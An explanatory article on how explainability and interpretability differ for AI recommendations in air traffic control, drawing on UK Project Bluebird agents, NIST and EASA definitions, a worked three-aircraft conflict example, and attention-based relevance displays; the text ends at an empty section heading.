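# Explainability and interpretability of AI recommendations in safety-critical work: what each demands of the operator

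## What does a controller do with an AI recommendation?

Explainability and interpretability let a person judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system's advice before acting on it. A system is explainable if its user can know how it reached a recommendation, and interpretable if its user can understand why it recommends this action in the present situation. Both matter when a trained operator, such as a ship's officer, remote pilot or doctor, has little time to accept or decline the advice and must answer for the result. Air traffic control is a good main case because its safety rules are exact numbers, and because researchers in the United Kingdom have built AI agents (programs that observe the traffic and choose instructions for it) and shown them to qualified controllers.

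### Sectors, clearances and separation

An air traffic controller's first duty is to keep aircraft from colliding. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), an observational study of UK operations rooms, describes two further aims that controllers pursue once the traffic is safe: orderliness, which means giving few instructions, and expeditiousness, which means getting aircraft through without delay.

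Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, which are blocks of airspace with a boundary on the map, a floor and a ceiling. The London Area Control Centre has 32 of them (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). Staff merge neighbouring sectors into groups to balance the workload, and typically 5 to 15 groups are open at once. One tactical controller runs each group and speaks to the pilots, often with the help of a planning controller who coordinates with the controllers of neighbouring groups.

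Heights in this airspace are given as flight levels, in hundreds of feet, so level 350 is 35,000 feet. The London Middle sector runs from level 215 to level 305 above some of Europe's busiest airports. Most aircraft in it are climbing or descending, as Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026) note in *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*.

A controller moves traffic by issuing clearances. A clearance instructs or permits one aircraft to turn to a heading, fly direct to a named point, climb or descend to a level, or change speed. The pilot reads it back over the radio and the controller confirms it. Before an aircraft leaves the sector, the controller must agree with the next sector's controller where it will cross the boundary and at what level. Controllers call this agreement a coordination and regard a failure to honour it as bad controlling.

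Separation is the minimum distance between aircraft, here 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft may cross 1,000 feet directly above another. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation if nobody changes anything. UK training sets a stricter standard, as Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Trainees must *ensure* separation, meaning that the clearances already in force would keep the aircraft apart without further instructions. For example, if an aircraft has to climb through the level of another whose path it will cross, a trainee who clears it all the way up and hopes it will be through in time has not ensured separation. The trainee can ensure separation by stopping the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and letting it continue once the two have passed.

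### What present tools do

Controllers already use software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. In the UK's upper airspace, it bases these predictions on the clearances in force, as Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*. Another safeguard, the short-term conflict alert, has been in use for several decades. Some warnings are false, and controllers learn which ones to discount.

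None of these tools proposes a remedy. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that air traffic control was still a manual task after more than fifty years of research on automating it. The closest system they identified was ARGOS, a prototype from the European organisation Eurocontrol. It relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and was not yet in operation when they wrote.

The United States has since put an AI adviser into service, though for a different job. In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, a planning tool meant to cut delays, in limited form around Washington. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it combines 200 data streams to anticipate demand and weather hours, days or weeks ahead. FAA staff are supposed to review its suggestions before acting on them. The suggestions go to traffic managers,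 who plan flows across the whole airspace. The head of the company that builds SMART stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that controllers will still keep the aircraft apart.

A warning indicates that two aircraft will come too close and leaves the controller to choose the remedy. A recommendation includes a remedy, so the controller must check that the proposed clearance resolves the conflict, creates no new one, and still allows every aircraft to leave the sector as agreed. If the system shows only the clearance, she has to work all of this out herself from the radar picture, and much of the benefit of the recommendation is lost.

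### Advising and controlling

How AI agents would be used in the operations room is still undecided, but Procter and Rouncefield (2026) describe two likely arrangements. In the advisory arrangement, the controller runs the sector and the agent recommends actions, which she can accept or reject. In the supervisory arrangement, the agent runs the sector, and the controller watches and steps in when she judges an action inappropriate.

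Under the advisory arrangement, a recommendation that the controller ignores never reaches a pilot. Under the supervisory arrangement, the agent's action goes ahead unless she stops it, so a moment's inattention has the same effect as approval. Explanations are useful in both, but under the advisory arrangement the controller must decide on each recommendation and needs grounds for doing so. One controller told Rob Procter, a social scientist at the University of Warwick, that an agent making suggestions would be interesting "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". Procter reported the remark in August 2026 in an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public; Stuff republished it. He also wrote that NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, is committed to keeping humans in the loop for the foreseeable future.

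*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study about an operational trial in a London sector, gives the most detailed account of the advisory arrangement. The agent follows live traffic and recommends clearances. The controller can accept, modify or override each recommendation, and only she speaks to the pilots, by radio as usual. The case study also warns that the boundary between the two arrangements can blur, because people who work beside effective automation tend to drift from controlling into monitoring even when the system only advises.

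The trial in that case study is imaginary. The case study describes it as a "plausible near-future scenario" and places the agent in simulation-based research. In the scenario, the agent has also passed a training-college exam, which no agent in the published results has done.

### Project Bluebird

The agents come from Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. When the project began, the University of Exeter valued it at £13.75 million and said it aimed to produce the world's first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. NATS's overview, *Project Bluebird*, now describes a more modest use, in which the agents may one day help and "potentially advise" controllers. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta, who were reporting for *Aerospace America*, that an autonomous controller would take a very long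 time to pass regulation, so the partners plan to see how far such a system can get and then step back to nearer-term uses. A NATS software engineer said the medium-term use was decision support.

The project's main tool is a digital twin, a simulated copy of the London Area Control airspace. Pepper and colleagues built it from the records of more than 20 million flights and connected it to a live data feed. A user marks one or more sectors as simulated. Aircraft elsewhere follow their real tracks, recorded or live. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the twin simulates its motion, and an agent or a human issues the clearances. The twin draws climb rates and speeds from their distribution in past flights, and it gives agents a wind forecast but not the true wind, because real controllers never know exactly how an aircraft will perform either.

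The project had produced five mature agents by January 2026. The two that matter most for explanation are Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which uses optimisation to search for efficient plans. Carvell and colleagues gave both agents the simulator exam from the five-month basic course for new NATS trainees. Instructors watched three half-hour runs for each agent, and a certified assessor graded four competencies. In January 2025 Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four, and Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination. After revisions, Hawk retook the exam in August 2025 and was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination. It still failed the exam because it was unsatisfactory in safety and a pass requires all four competencies.

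The failing grade in safety came from faults that a controller would miss by checking only whether aircraft stayed 5 miles apart. Hawk kept the aircraft separated throughout, yet the assessor recorded one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Falcon's runs also had no loss of separation, but the assessor found several situations in which safety was not ensured. The exam covers only the first stage of training, in a fictional sector, so the agents would probably do worse with real traffic.

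Karp and Iannotta also described a more ambitious "shadow" trial for 2026. A one-way link would carry live flight data out of the London operations room to an agent, which would use it to instruct digital copies of the aircraft inside the twin. Researchers would compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty. In a preparatory trial with historic traffic, an agent had controlled the London Middle sector while human controllers handled the sector above and afterwards commented on the agent's work.

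As of early October 2026, there is no public report that the shadow trial has taken place. In January, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as a project aim. Neither NATS's March project update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), nor Procter's August article mentions it. A NATS researcher interviewed in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* spoke of a "live trial", but he was referring to the training-college exam. Henderson and colleagues did use a live data stream, but to forecast controllers' workload up to 45 minutes ahead, a separate task from running an agent.

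Even a successful shadow trial would not show how controllers use an agent's recommendations. It would measure how well the agent controls traffic, but its design does not have the controllers on duty see the agent's choices, or accept or decline them. The closest evidence is *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), in which controllers watched Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector and commented aloud on displays meant to make the agents' behaviour understandable. Those controllers were judging an agent in charge of the sector, which did not need their consent to issue clearances.

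### An example with three aircraft

An invented case shows what a controller has to do with a single recommendation. Aircraft S is flying east and aircraft A is flying north, both at flight level 350. On their present courses they will pass 2 nautical miles apart in about six minutes, so they are in conflict. A third aircraft, B, is flying north beneath A at flight level 340 and at the same speed.

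A is due to leave the sector at level 340, but B is already at that level, so descending A now would resolve its conflict with S and create one with B. The descent would otherwise seem the simplest fix, because A needs that clearance anyway and it would put 1,000 feet between A and S. S cannot go down to 340 either, since it would meet B there at about the moment it passes A.

The agent recommends that S climb to level 360. Provided that S gets there before it comes within 5 miles of A, it will cross 1,000 feet above A and 2,000 feet above B. A stays at 350 until it has room to descend. The price is a climb that S did not need, and perhaps a later clearance to bring it back down. (Controllers also assign different levels to eastbound and westbound traffic. Carvell and colleagues left that rule out of the agents' exam, and the example does the same by treating 360 as open to S.)

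A controller who sees only "S, climb to 360" may well wonder why the agent is moving S when A has to go down anyway. The reason is B, which is easy to overlook because it is properly separated from A and no conflict warning points to it.

Here, a recommendation is right if a competent controller who knew all the traffic would find it safe and suitable at that moment. It would be wrong if, for example, another aircraft were already at level 360 on S's path and the agent had not accounted for it. The controller's decision has four possible outcomes.

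| | The controller accepts | The controller declines |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | S climbs and passes safely above A. | The controller must find another remedy, such as turning S behind A, while the two aircraft draw closer. |
| **The advice is wrong** | S climbs into a new conflict at level 360. | S avoids the new conflict, and the controller still has to separate S from A. |

A controller who changes the advice, say by delaying the climb, has declined it in the form the agent gave.

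Accepting wrong advice is the most dangerous of the four outcomes, but declining right advice usually wastes time and fuel, and sometimes reduces safety when little time remains. A controller who declines everything gets no benefit from the system and still has to read its recommendations. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and declining it when it is wrong. The share of recommendations that controllers accept is a poor measure of this, because a display that persuaded them to accept everything would put S above A in one case and into a new conflict in the other.

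## What is the difference between explainability and interpretability?

A controller who wonders why the agent recommends moving S rather than A may want to know how it arrived at the climb (explainability) or why the climb is a good idea (interpretability). This use of the two words follows the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023). In the framework, transparency answers "what happened" in the system, explainability answers "how" it made a decision, and interpretability answers "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

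In NIST's longer definitions, explainability is a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability is the meaning of its output, given the purpose it was designed for. Transparency mostly depends on how much information about a system and its outputs reaches the people who deal with it. For example, a timed log of every clearance an agent recommended would make the agent more transparent, but a controller reading the log would still not know how or why the agent chose those clearances.

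### Two answers to one recommendation

Procter and colleagues apply NIST's "how" and "why" to Hawk and Falcon. They use "transparency" more broadly than NIST does. Following a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, they call an agent transparent if it supports both explainability and interpretability.

After talking to controllers, they chose one kind of information for each property. For explainability, they displayed the relevant aircraft, meaning the other traffic that materially limits what the controller can safely and efficiently do with the aircraft she is considering a clearance for. For interpretability, they displayed the agent's plan, the sequence of clearances it intends to issue. The controller does not see most of what an engineer would call the mechanism, such as Hawk's rules or Falcon's optimisation method.

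Take the earlier example, in which the agent recommends that S climb to flight level 360. Suppose that the agent predicts every aircraft's path, tries out possible clearances for S and A, discards any that would lead to a loss of separation, and picks the one that adds least fuel and delay. A "how" answer might then be:

> The relevant aircraft are A and B. At level 350, S and A would pass 2 miles apart. Descending either of them to 340 would cause a conflict with B, so the agent discarded both options. Either turning S behind A or climbing S to 360 would keep all three aircraft separated. The climb costs less.

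A "why" answer to the same recommendation might be:

> S has to cross A's path, and A cannot descend yet because B is below it. With S at 360, all three aircraft are at different levels, so the crossing is safe without another instruction. A can still leave the sector at 340 as agreed, once it has room to descend.

Both answers mention B. The first gives steps in a calculation, while the second connects the clearance to a controller's goals: separation that is already ensured, few instructions, and an exit level that matches what was coordinated. An even shorter version, such as "S over the top, A is stuck above B", could be enough for her.

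An operator can have the first answer without the second. Suppose a different agent resolves every crossing conflict by moving whichever aircraft entered the sector later, and always tries a climb first. If it displayed that rule, the controller would know how it arrived at "S, climb to 360". But she would have no reason to think the climb suitable, because the order in which S and A entered the sector has no bearing on which one she should move.

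Something like this happened when controllers watched Hawk. They generally found its behaviour easy to interpret, and the display showed them the relevant aircraft and recent clearances. But they were baffled that Hawk was still vectoring one aircraft, AKK8 (steering it by assigned headings), when a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," said one controller, who called it over-controlling.

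For the opposite case, suppose that a neural network trained on past clearances recommends the climb, and a separate program inspects the traffic and writes, "S passes above A; B blocks A's descent." This is true, and the controller can check it on the radar and reasonably accept the advice. But she still doesn't know how the network arrived at the climb. It may have picked 360 because flights on that route usually climb at about that point, in which case B did not affect the recommendation.

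An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the output, and this one does not. After seeing a few such explanations, the controller could conclude that the agent always checks the levels above and below, and look less carefully when another aircraft is already at flight level 360.

### The psychology behind NIST's definitions

The framework cites *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a review published by NIST. Broniatowski argues that explanation and interpretation are different representations in a person's mind. If so, anyone who calls a system explainable or interpretable needs to say for whom.

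In his account, an explanation describes the process that produced an output, usually in detail and without regard to the situation. An interpretation is simpler and conveys what the output means for a decision. In his simplest example, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation for the driver is that the car needs a mechanic.

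The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people remember and use information. According to the theory, people encode information in several forms, including a verbatim form, which keeps the exact words or figures, and a gist, which keeps their bottom-line meaning. They encode the two in parallel rather than working out the gist from the verbatim form. When they decide, they prefer the least precise form that still lets them tell the options apart, and experts do this more than novices.

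One of Broniatowski's examples shows that a gist is more than a rounded-off number. Several programs classify online accounts as malicious or harmless. One is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would prefer the first. An expert who knows that the two classes are equally common in the training data sees that the first does little better than a coin toss, and that the second would be right 73.3% of the time if she swapped its labels. Her conclusions depend on what she already knew, so she could not have got them from more decimal places.

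His medical example is closer to the operator's situation. A system advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a respiratory infection. To explain the advice, the system could list the patient's symptoms, multiply each by its weight in the model and add up the results, which come to a 5–10% chance that the illness is bacterial. To interpret the advice, it would state that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. A doctor can weigh these reasons against what she knows about the patient. If he is especially prone to bacterial infection, she may understand the advice and still prescribe antibiotics.

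Broniatowski concludes that explainability is mainly useful to developers, who have to debug and improve a system, and interpretability to regulators, policymakers and general users. He adds that the division is not absolute. A controller, for example, does not debug the agent but still needs to know whether it took B into account, which is a fact about how it reached its output. She does not need the details of the calculation.

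The evidence for the theory comes largely from people reading numbers, texts and medical risks, so it does not directly show what a controller with a few minutes to spare needs. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* that no one had systematically measured the two properties in AI systems, so they planned an experiment on antibiotic prescribing. Medical students and doctors would read eight descriptions of emergency patients and decide on treatment. Most would have advice from one of two simple models, and a control group would have none. Beforehand, some would receive a literal description of the model and others its gist, in either computing or clinical terms.

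The researchers expect that people with a poor grasp of the gist will defer to the model even when it is wrong. One of their proposed measures fits poorly with that prediction. They expect people to agree with a model more often when it is explainable and interpretable, but a doctor who really understands a piece of wrong advice should agree with it less often. When they presented the plan, they had not yet finalised the scenarios or run a pilot.

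### Other uses of the same words

Outside NIST, writers often use the two terms inconsistently. Atf and Lewis, writing about explanations and trust, note that many authors treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. They themselves use interpretability for the analysis of a system's underlying reasoning and explainability for a description of the factors that drove a decision.

A common distinction in machine learning depends on how engineers built the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys what is known about the field. She calls a model explainable if it is a black box, meaning people cannot follow its workings, and engineers have built a second model afterwards to account for it. Hawk follows rules taken from experts, so it would probably count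 as interpretable in Rudin's sense, but that did not help the controllers with AKK8.

A model used to predict risk in pneumonia patients shows the same gap. Its designers restricted its form so that doctors could inspect the effect of each factor separately, and asthma appeared to lower the risk. Doctors had to supply the reason, because the model did not contain it. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they did better than average. Someone who could read the model but did not know about this practice might have concluded that asthma protects people.

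Explanations added afterwards have a different weakness. LIME, a popular technique of this kind, fits a simple model that approximates how a complicated one behaves near a single prediction. In a well-known case, LIME indicated that an image classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. This is useful to a developer, but as Broniatowski points out, LIME describes a substitute whose results only correlate with those of the original, and it gave no information about how the classifier would do on pictures without snow. Rudin argues that such substitutes can mislead people, and that developers should use a simple model from the start when the stakes are high.

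In air traffic research, *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms almost the other way round from NIST. It assigns "how it works" to transparency, and "why" and "why not something else" to explainability. A conflict detection tool that reveals a neural network's algorithm is therefore transparent, but it is not explainable if controllers cannot understand the algorithm. A tool that reports converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes, while its makers keep its logic secret, is explainable but not transparent. NIST would call the second tool interpretable, if anything.

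The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, defines explainability in a concept paper on machine learning, the second issue of which AINonline (2024) reported as just released in March 2024. The definition concerns how an application produces its results. The information has to be understandable, reliable and relevant, and it has to come at the right time and in the right detail. EASA then distinguishes two kinds by audience:

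- Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want a detailed view of the system's inner workings. They use it to find errors and bias, for example, or to establish where the model stops being dependable.
- Operational explainability is for pilots, controllers and other end users. It should help them to anticipate what the system will do and to understand its decisions.

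EASA's definition mentions only "how", but what it wants for operators includes some of NIST's "why". In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA grouped transparency and explainability under one theme.

| Source | What "explainability" refers to | What the source contrasts it with |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | How the system made a decision | Interpretability: why it made the decision and what that means to the user |
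| Procter and colleagues | How the agent decides, displayed as relevant aircraft | Interpretability: why it decides so, displayed as plans |
| Rudin, quoted by Broniatowski | A second model that accounts for a black box afterwards | Interpretability: the model's own form is constrained to be useful or to fit knowledge of the field |
| Atf and Lewis | A description of the factors that drove a decision | Interpretability: analysis of the system's underlying reasoning |
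| Fennedy and colleagues | Why the system did this and not something else | Transparency: what the system is doing and how it works |
| EASA | How the application produces its results, in a form that suits the person | No second property; it separates operators' needs from those of developers and investigators |

These differences affect how to read research findings. If a survey found that controllers want more explainability, a designer who follows NIST would show them more about how the agent decides, while one who follows Fennedy and colleagues would show them more about its reasons.

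### Is "why" only "how" at a higher level?

Broniatowski gives some support to the view that NIST's two questions are really one, which would make the distinction matter less. He writes in his review that designing for explainability or interpretability arguably comes down to choosing the right level of abstraction. He draws on Jens Rasmussen, who studied how engineers think about complex systems such as nuclear power plants. Rasmussen described a system in levels, with its physical parts at the bottom and its purpose at the top. Moving down a level answers "how?", and moving up answers "why?".

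The climb fits this scheme well. S should climb to 360 to pass above A, and should pass above A to stay separated from it at the crossing. Passing above A is therefore both why S should climb and how S and A will stay separated, so the same statement can answer a "why" or a "how" depending on the question. On this view, a designer who has a complete account of the agent's workings already has the "why", and only needs to summarise it at the level at which controllers think.

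An objection to this is that moving up the levels leads to the purpose the designers gave the system, which may not be the purpose the operator has to serve. Elsewhere in the review, Broniatowski ties interpretation to the user's own goals and values. One of his examples is a program meant to sort job applications by merit. An engineer can describe exactly how it rejected a candidate. But if it sorts by age or race, it is a poor program, and we learn this by comparing what it does with the purpose of the interviews.

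Something similar could happen with S. The agent's top-level instruction is to find the cheapest option that keeps everyone separated. Suppose there is an agreement that S will enter the next sector at level 350 a few minutes after the crossing, but the agent's data doesn't include it. "The climb is the cheapest safe option" would then be a true and complete account of the agent's reasons. But the controller would also want to know whether she can get S back down in time or must ask her colleague to accept it at 360, and no summary of the agent's calculation would contain the answer.

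Part of the difficulty is that a "why" question can be a request for a cause or for a justification. The controllers' question about AKK8 can be read either way. If they wanted the cause, the answer was presumably some rule of Hawk's that kept the aircraft on a heading, and they lacked a better account of how Hawk worked. If they wanted a justification, there may have been none, as they already suspected when they called Hawk's handling of the aircraft over-controlling. A controller needs the justification to decide whether to accept the recommendation in front of her. The cause helps her predict where the agent will go wrong next.

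The findings of Procter and colleagues fit the second view better. Controllers judged the agents by the standards of good controlling, and the researchers concluded that controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe agent if it falls short of them. The findings are preliminary, so they illustrate the point more than they prove it.

The standard of good practice also seems to affect the "how" answer. Calling an aircraft relevant means judging that it materially limits what the controller can do, and controllers disputed some of Hawk's judgements of this kind. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because of a catch-up speed of 12 knots, which they considered "basically nothing". A list of relevant aircraft therefore answers much of the "how" question and a little of the "why" question, so the two are better understood as questions to ask about any display than as two kinds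 of display.

### Specifications that leave the words undefined

Suppose an air traffic control provider's contract for an advisory agent requires its recommendations to be "explainable and interpretable". A supplier who reads "interpretable" as Rudin does would offer a rule-based agent like Hawk, and might rule out one like Falcon because its optimisation is hard to follow. A supplier who follows NIST could offer either, but would have to show that controllers understand the point of the clearances, and Hawk might fail that test on cases like AKK8. A supplier could claim to meet the "explainable" requirement with a chart of the factors that weighed most in the model, even if no controller could use it in the time she has.

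Without a definition of interpretability, the provider also cannot test what it has bought. An engineer can inspect the model to check much of what Rudin means by interpretability. Interpretability in NIST's sense depends on the user, so testing it requires controllers and realistic traffic. If the term is left undefined, the provider and the supplier may disagree about who should do the testing.

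TAPAS, a European research project, built prototypes to explain automated air traffic tools. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the project acknowledged that it saw little reason to distinguish explainability from transparency when it set the requirements for its prototype. If controllers are dissatisfied with a display designed this way, it is harder to tell whether they could not see what the system had done or the point of it.

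The wording will matter more as guidance turns into rules. EASA has already proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A specification could avoid this problem by stating what the operator must be able to do. For example, it could require that a qualified controller who sees "S, climb to 360" can name A and B as the aircraft that limited the choice, and can tell what the climb is for before S has to start it.

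## How can a system show which aircraft it took into account?

A controller can name A and B as the aircraft that limited the choice only if the system picks them out from the other traffic on her screen. Project Bluebird aims to do this. In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), Procter says one route to transparency is an agent that always reveals which aircraft it is taking into account, and why. Hawk and Falcon look for particular aircraft as they work, so they can display what they find. A neural network trained on simulated traffic keeps no list of the aircraft it took into account, so its developers have to work one out afterwards, and the available methods can produce different lists.

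### What "took into account" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings:

- **Input:** the system received the aircraft's position, level and speed.
- **Conflict test:** the system checked the aircraft against the subject aircraft, S, and predicted a loss of separation.
- **Difference:** the system would have recommended something else if the aircraft had not been there.

If the earlier example included a fourth aircraft, C, 60 miles away and flying away from the others, the three meanings would give three different lists.

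| Aircraft | In the input? | Flagged by a conflict test against S? | Would the advice change without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes: S could stay at 350 with no instruction to anyone |
| B | Yes | No | Yes: A could descend to 340 instead |
| C | Yes | No | No |

A display of every aircraft in an agent's input would mostly repeat the radar picture, but it would be useful when data goes missing, because the agent cannot allow for an aircraft that isn't in its input. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* warns that a radar gap or an out-of-date flight plan could make an agent's recommendations unreliable without any obvious signal to the controller.

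A controller who sees aircraft A and B highlighted will probably assume that both affected the agent's recommendation. If the display instead shows the results of a conflict test, or the nearest traffic, she misunderstands how the agent reached that recommendation.

### The conflict test

The simplest conflict test assumes that two aircraft will keep their present course and speed, and works out how close they will get. Let r be the position of the other aircraft relative to the subject aircraft, and v its velocity relative to the subject aircraft. After t minutes the relative position is r + vt. The distance between them is smallest when

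> t = −(r·v) / (v·v)

and at that moment it is |r + vt|. The dot product r·v means multiplying the two east–west components, multiplying the two north–south components, and adding the results. A negative t means that the aircraft have already passed their closest point and are moving apart.

S is at (0, 0) and A is at (43, −40), so A is 43 nautical miles east of S and 40 south. They had about six minutes when the example began, and these positions are from a little later. Both fly at 8 miles a minute, S to the east and A to the north. Relative to S, A moves 8 miles west and 8 miles north every minute, so v = (−8, 8).

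> r·v = 43 × (−8) + (−40) × 8 = −664
>
> v·v = 64 + 64 = 128
>
> t = 664 / 128 ≈ 5.2 minutes
>
> r + vt ≈ (1.5, 1.5), a distance of about 2.1 nautical miles

Both aircraft are at flight level 350, so a closest approach of 2.1 miles is a conflict. They come within 5 miles about 24 seconds before that point, so S has roughly 4.8 minutes to reach level 360.

B is directly beneath A and flying at the same speed. Like A, it will pass 2.1 miles from S in 5.2 minutes. But S is 1,000 feet above B, which is enough vertical separation, and will be 2,000 feet above it after the recommended climb. A and B have no relative velocity, so they stay 1,000 feet apart. No pair that includes B fails the test, so a display based on the test would highlight only A.

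B never conflicts with S, yet without it the advice would change from "S, climb to 360" to "A, descend to 340".

A system can find B by also applying the same test to the clearances it is considering. With S at 340, S and B would pass 2.1 miles apart at the same level. With A at 340, A and B would be in the same place. If the system records which aircraft ruled out each option, it can put B on the list with the reason.

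Straight-line prediction is also sensitive to small errors. If A flies 12 knots faster than the system assumed, the closest distance becomes 2.8 miles instead of 2.1. That makes no difference here, but an error of that size could turn a predicted gap of just over 5 miles into a loss of separation. Carvell and colleagues point out that ensured separation has to hold however the weather changes and however slowly a pilot responds. A test that allows for these variations will flag more aircraft.

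### How Hawk and Falcon choose

Hawk uses a decision tree, a series of checks in which each answer leads to another check or to an action. The tree's main rules keep aircraft separated and resolve conflicts, and its iterative rules are meant to shorten each aircraft's path and the time it spends below its cruising level. Procter and colleagues explain that Hawk marks an aircraft as relevant if it risks losing separation with the subject aircraft. If S is the subject, Hawk would mark A and probably not B.

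How far ahead Hawk looks also limits its list of aircraft. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Bluebird's rule-based agent as a fixed set of reactive heuristics with a short-horizon simulation. In the January 2025 exam, the assessor similarly commented that Hawk seemed to know about conflicting traffic and to have short-term plans, but did not always seem to consider the bigger picture. Its developers then changed it to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August the assessor noted forward planning.

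The same paper argues that agents of this kind generally assume that a standard manoeuvre will be safe in a familiar geometry. A third aircraft can make that assumption false. A rule that sends one of two crossing aircraft down is safe only when nothing is underneath, so someone has to write a check for B.

Falcon represents each aircraft's path through the sector as a series of waypoints with a flight level at each. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES then produces a batch of variations, scores them, moves towards the better ones and repeats. Good plans are safe and efficient, and get each aircraft to its agreed exit.

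Optimising every plan at once becomes harder as traffic grows. Falcon selects the aircraft in stages. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first tries to find the most efficient plan for it and identifies the aircraft relevant to that plan. It then adds the aircraft relevant to those, and finally optimises the plans of the whole group together.

In the example, the most efficient plan for S is to continue east at 350, which makes A relevant. A's best plan includes a descent to 340, where B is in the way, so Falcon would presumably add B to the list too. It can then compare moving S with moving A, taking into account B's effect on A's descent. The details depend on exactly how Falcon determines relevance at each stage.

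Falcon optimises the plans of the aircraft on the list together, so the list is part of how it reaches its recommendation. But an aircraft on the list did not necessarily change the result. A fifth aircraft might be on the list because it is relevant to B, even though the best plans for the other aircraft are the same with or without it. The controller would see it highlighted and could waste time looking for its connection with S.

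Procter and colleagues define relevant aircraft and add a note explaining that these are traffic that could lead to a loss of separation. Aircraft A fits both the definition and the note. Aircraft B fits the definition because it blocks two alternatives to the climb, but it fits the note only if one considers clearances that nobody has issued. A supplier and a controller could easily read the same definition and expect different lists of aircraft.

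### Attention weights in a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent controls simulated traffic, receives rewards for results such as keeping aircraft apart and near their routes, and adjusts its behavior to increase those rewards. It learns a policy, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given traffic situation.

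Bluebird has trained an agent of this kind. According to the explainable reinforcement learning case study, its network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 8,320 adjustable numbers. The input includes bearings, distances, vertical separations and deviations from planned routes. All of this passes through the same layers, and no step sorts the aircraft into relevant and irrelevant.

The case study describes attention as a promising way to get round this. Attention is a component of many modern networks that controls how much information from each part of the input goes into the next stage. For every aircraft, the network computes three sets of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of S with the key of each other aircraft to get a score. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. In the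 standard notation,

> Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each key and softmax is the conversion into weights. If the scores for A, B and C were 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A display could highlight A strongly and B faintly, and leave C alone.

The attention weights need no extra computing, since the network already produces them. But the network's designers have to build attention in from the start, and they may have done so for a purpose other than explanation. For example, the agent in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) uses attention to condense a changing number of surrounding aircraft into a summary of fixed length.

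In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) tried using attention weights to show which aircraft a network took into account for arrivals at Incheon airport in South Korea. They trained the network on four months of surveillance data to predict where aircraft would fly, then coloured the aircraft by their attention weights. In their example, the network first gives most weight to AC2 when predicting the path of AC3, because AC2 is just ahead on the same arrival route. A controller then sends AC8 on a shortcut that puts it ahead of AC3 in the landing order, and the weight on AC8 rises.

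This looks sensible, and Chai and colleagues treat a high weight as a sign of influence. But they did not remove AC8 and check whether the predicted path of AC3 changed, so the example does not establish that AC8 influenced the prediction. They also describe these results as preliminary. The network predicts what traffic will do rather than recommending what a controller should do.

Which aircraft appear to matter also depends on which weights one looks at. The model in *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) has three layers, each with eight attention heads that compute their own weights, so it has 24 sets of weights between aircraft. For one flight into Incheon, KAL690, the weights in the first layer were mostly on the flight itself. In later layers they moved to two aircraft with similar predicted landing times. In the second layer, a fourth aircraft, ABL748,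 also had a high weight, although it was not next to KAL690 in the landing order.

The paper's suggested reason is that controllers were lengthening ABL748's path, which made the order of arrivals uncertain. That may be right, but people can think of a reason for almost any aircraft after seeing it highlighted. The paper says more validation is needed and proposes comparing the weights with controllers' eye movements. This would show whether the network's weights resemble human attention, but not whether they are faithful, because a network might put weight on the aircraft a controller looks at and still base its output on something else.

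### Removing aircraft one at a time

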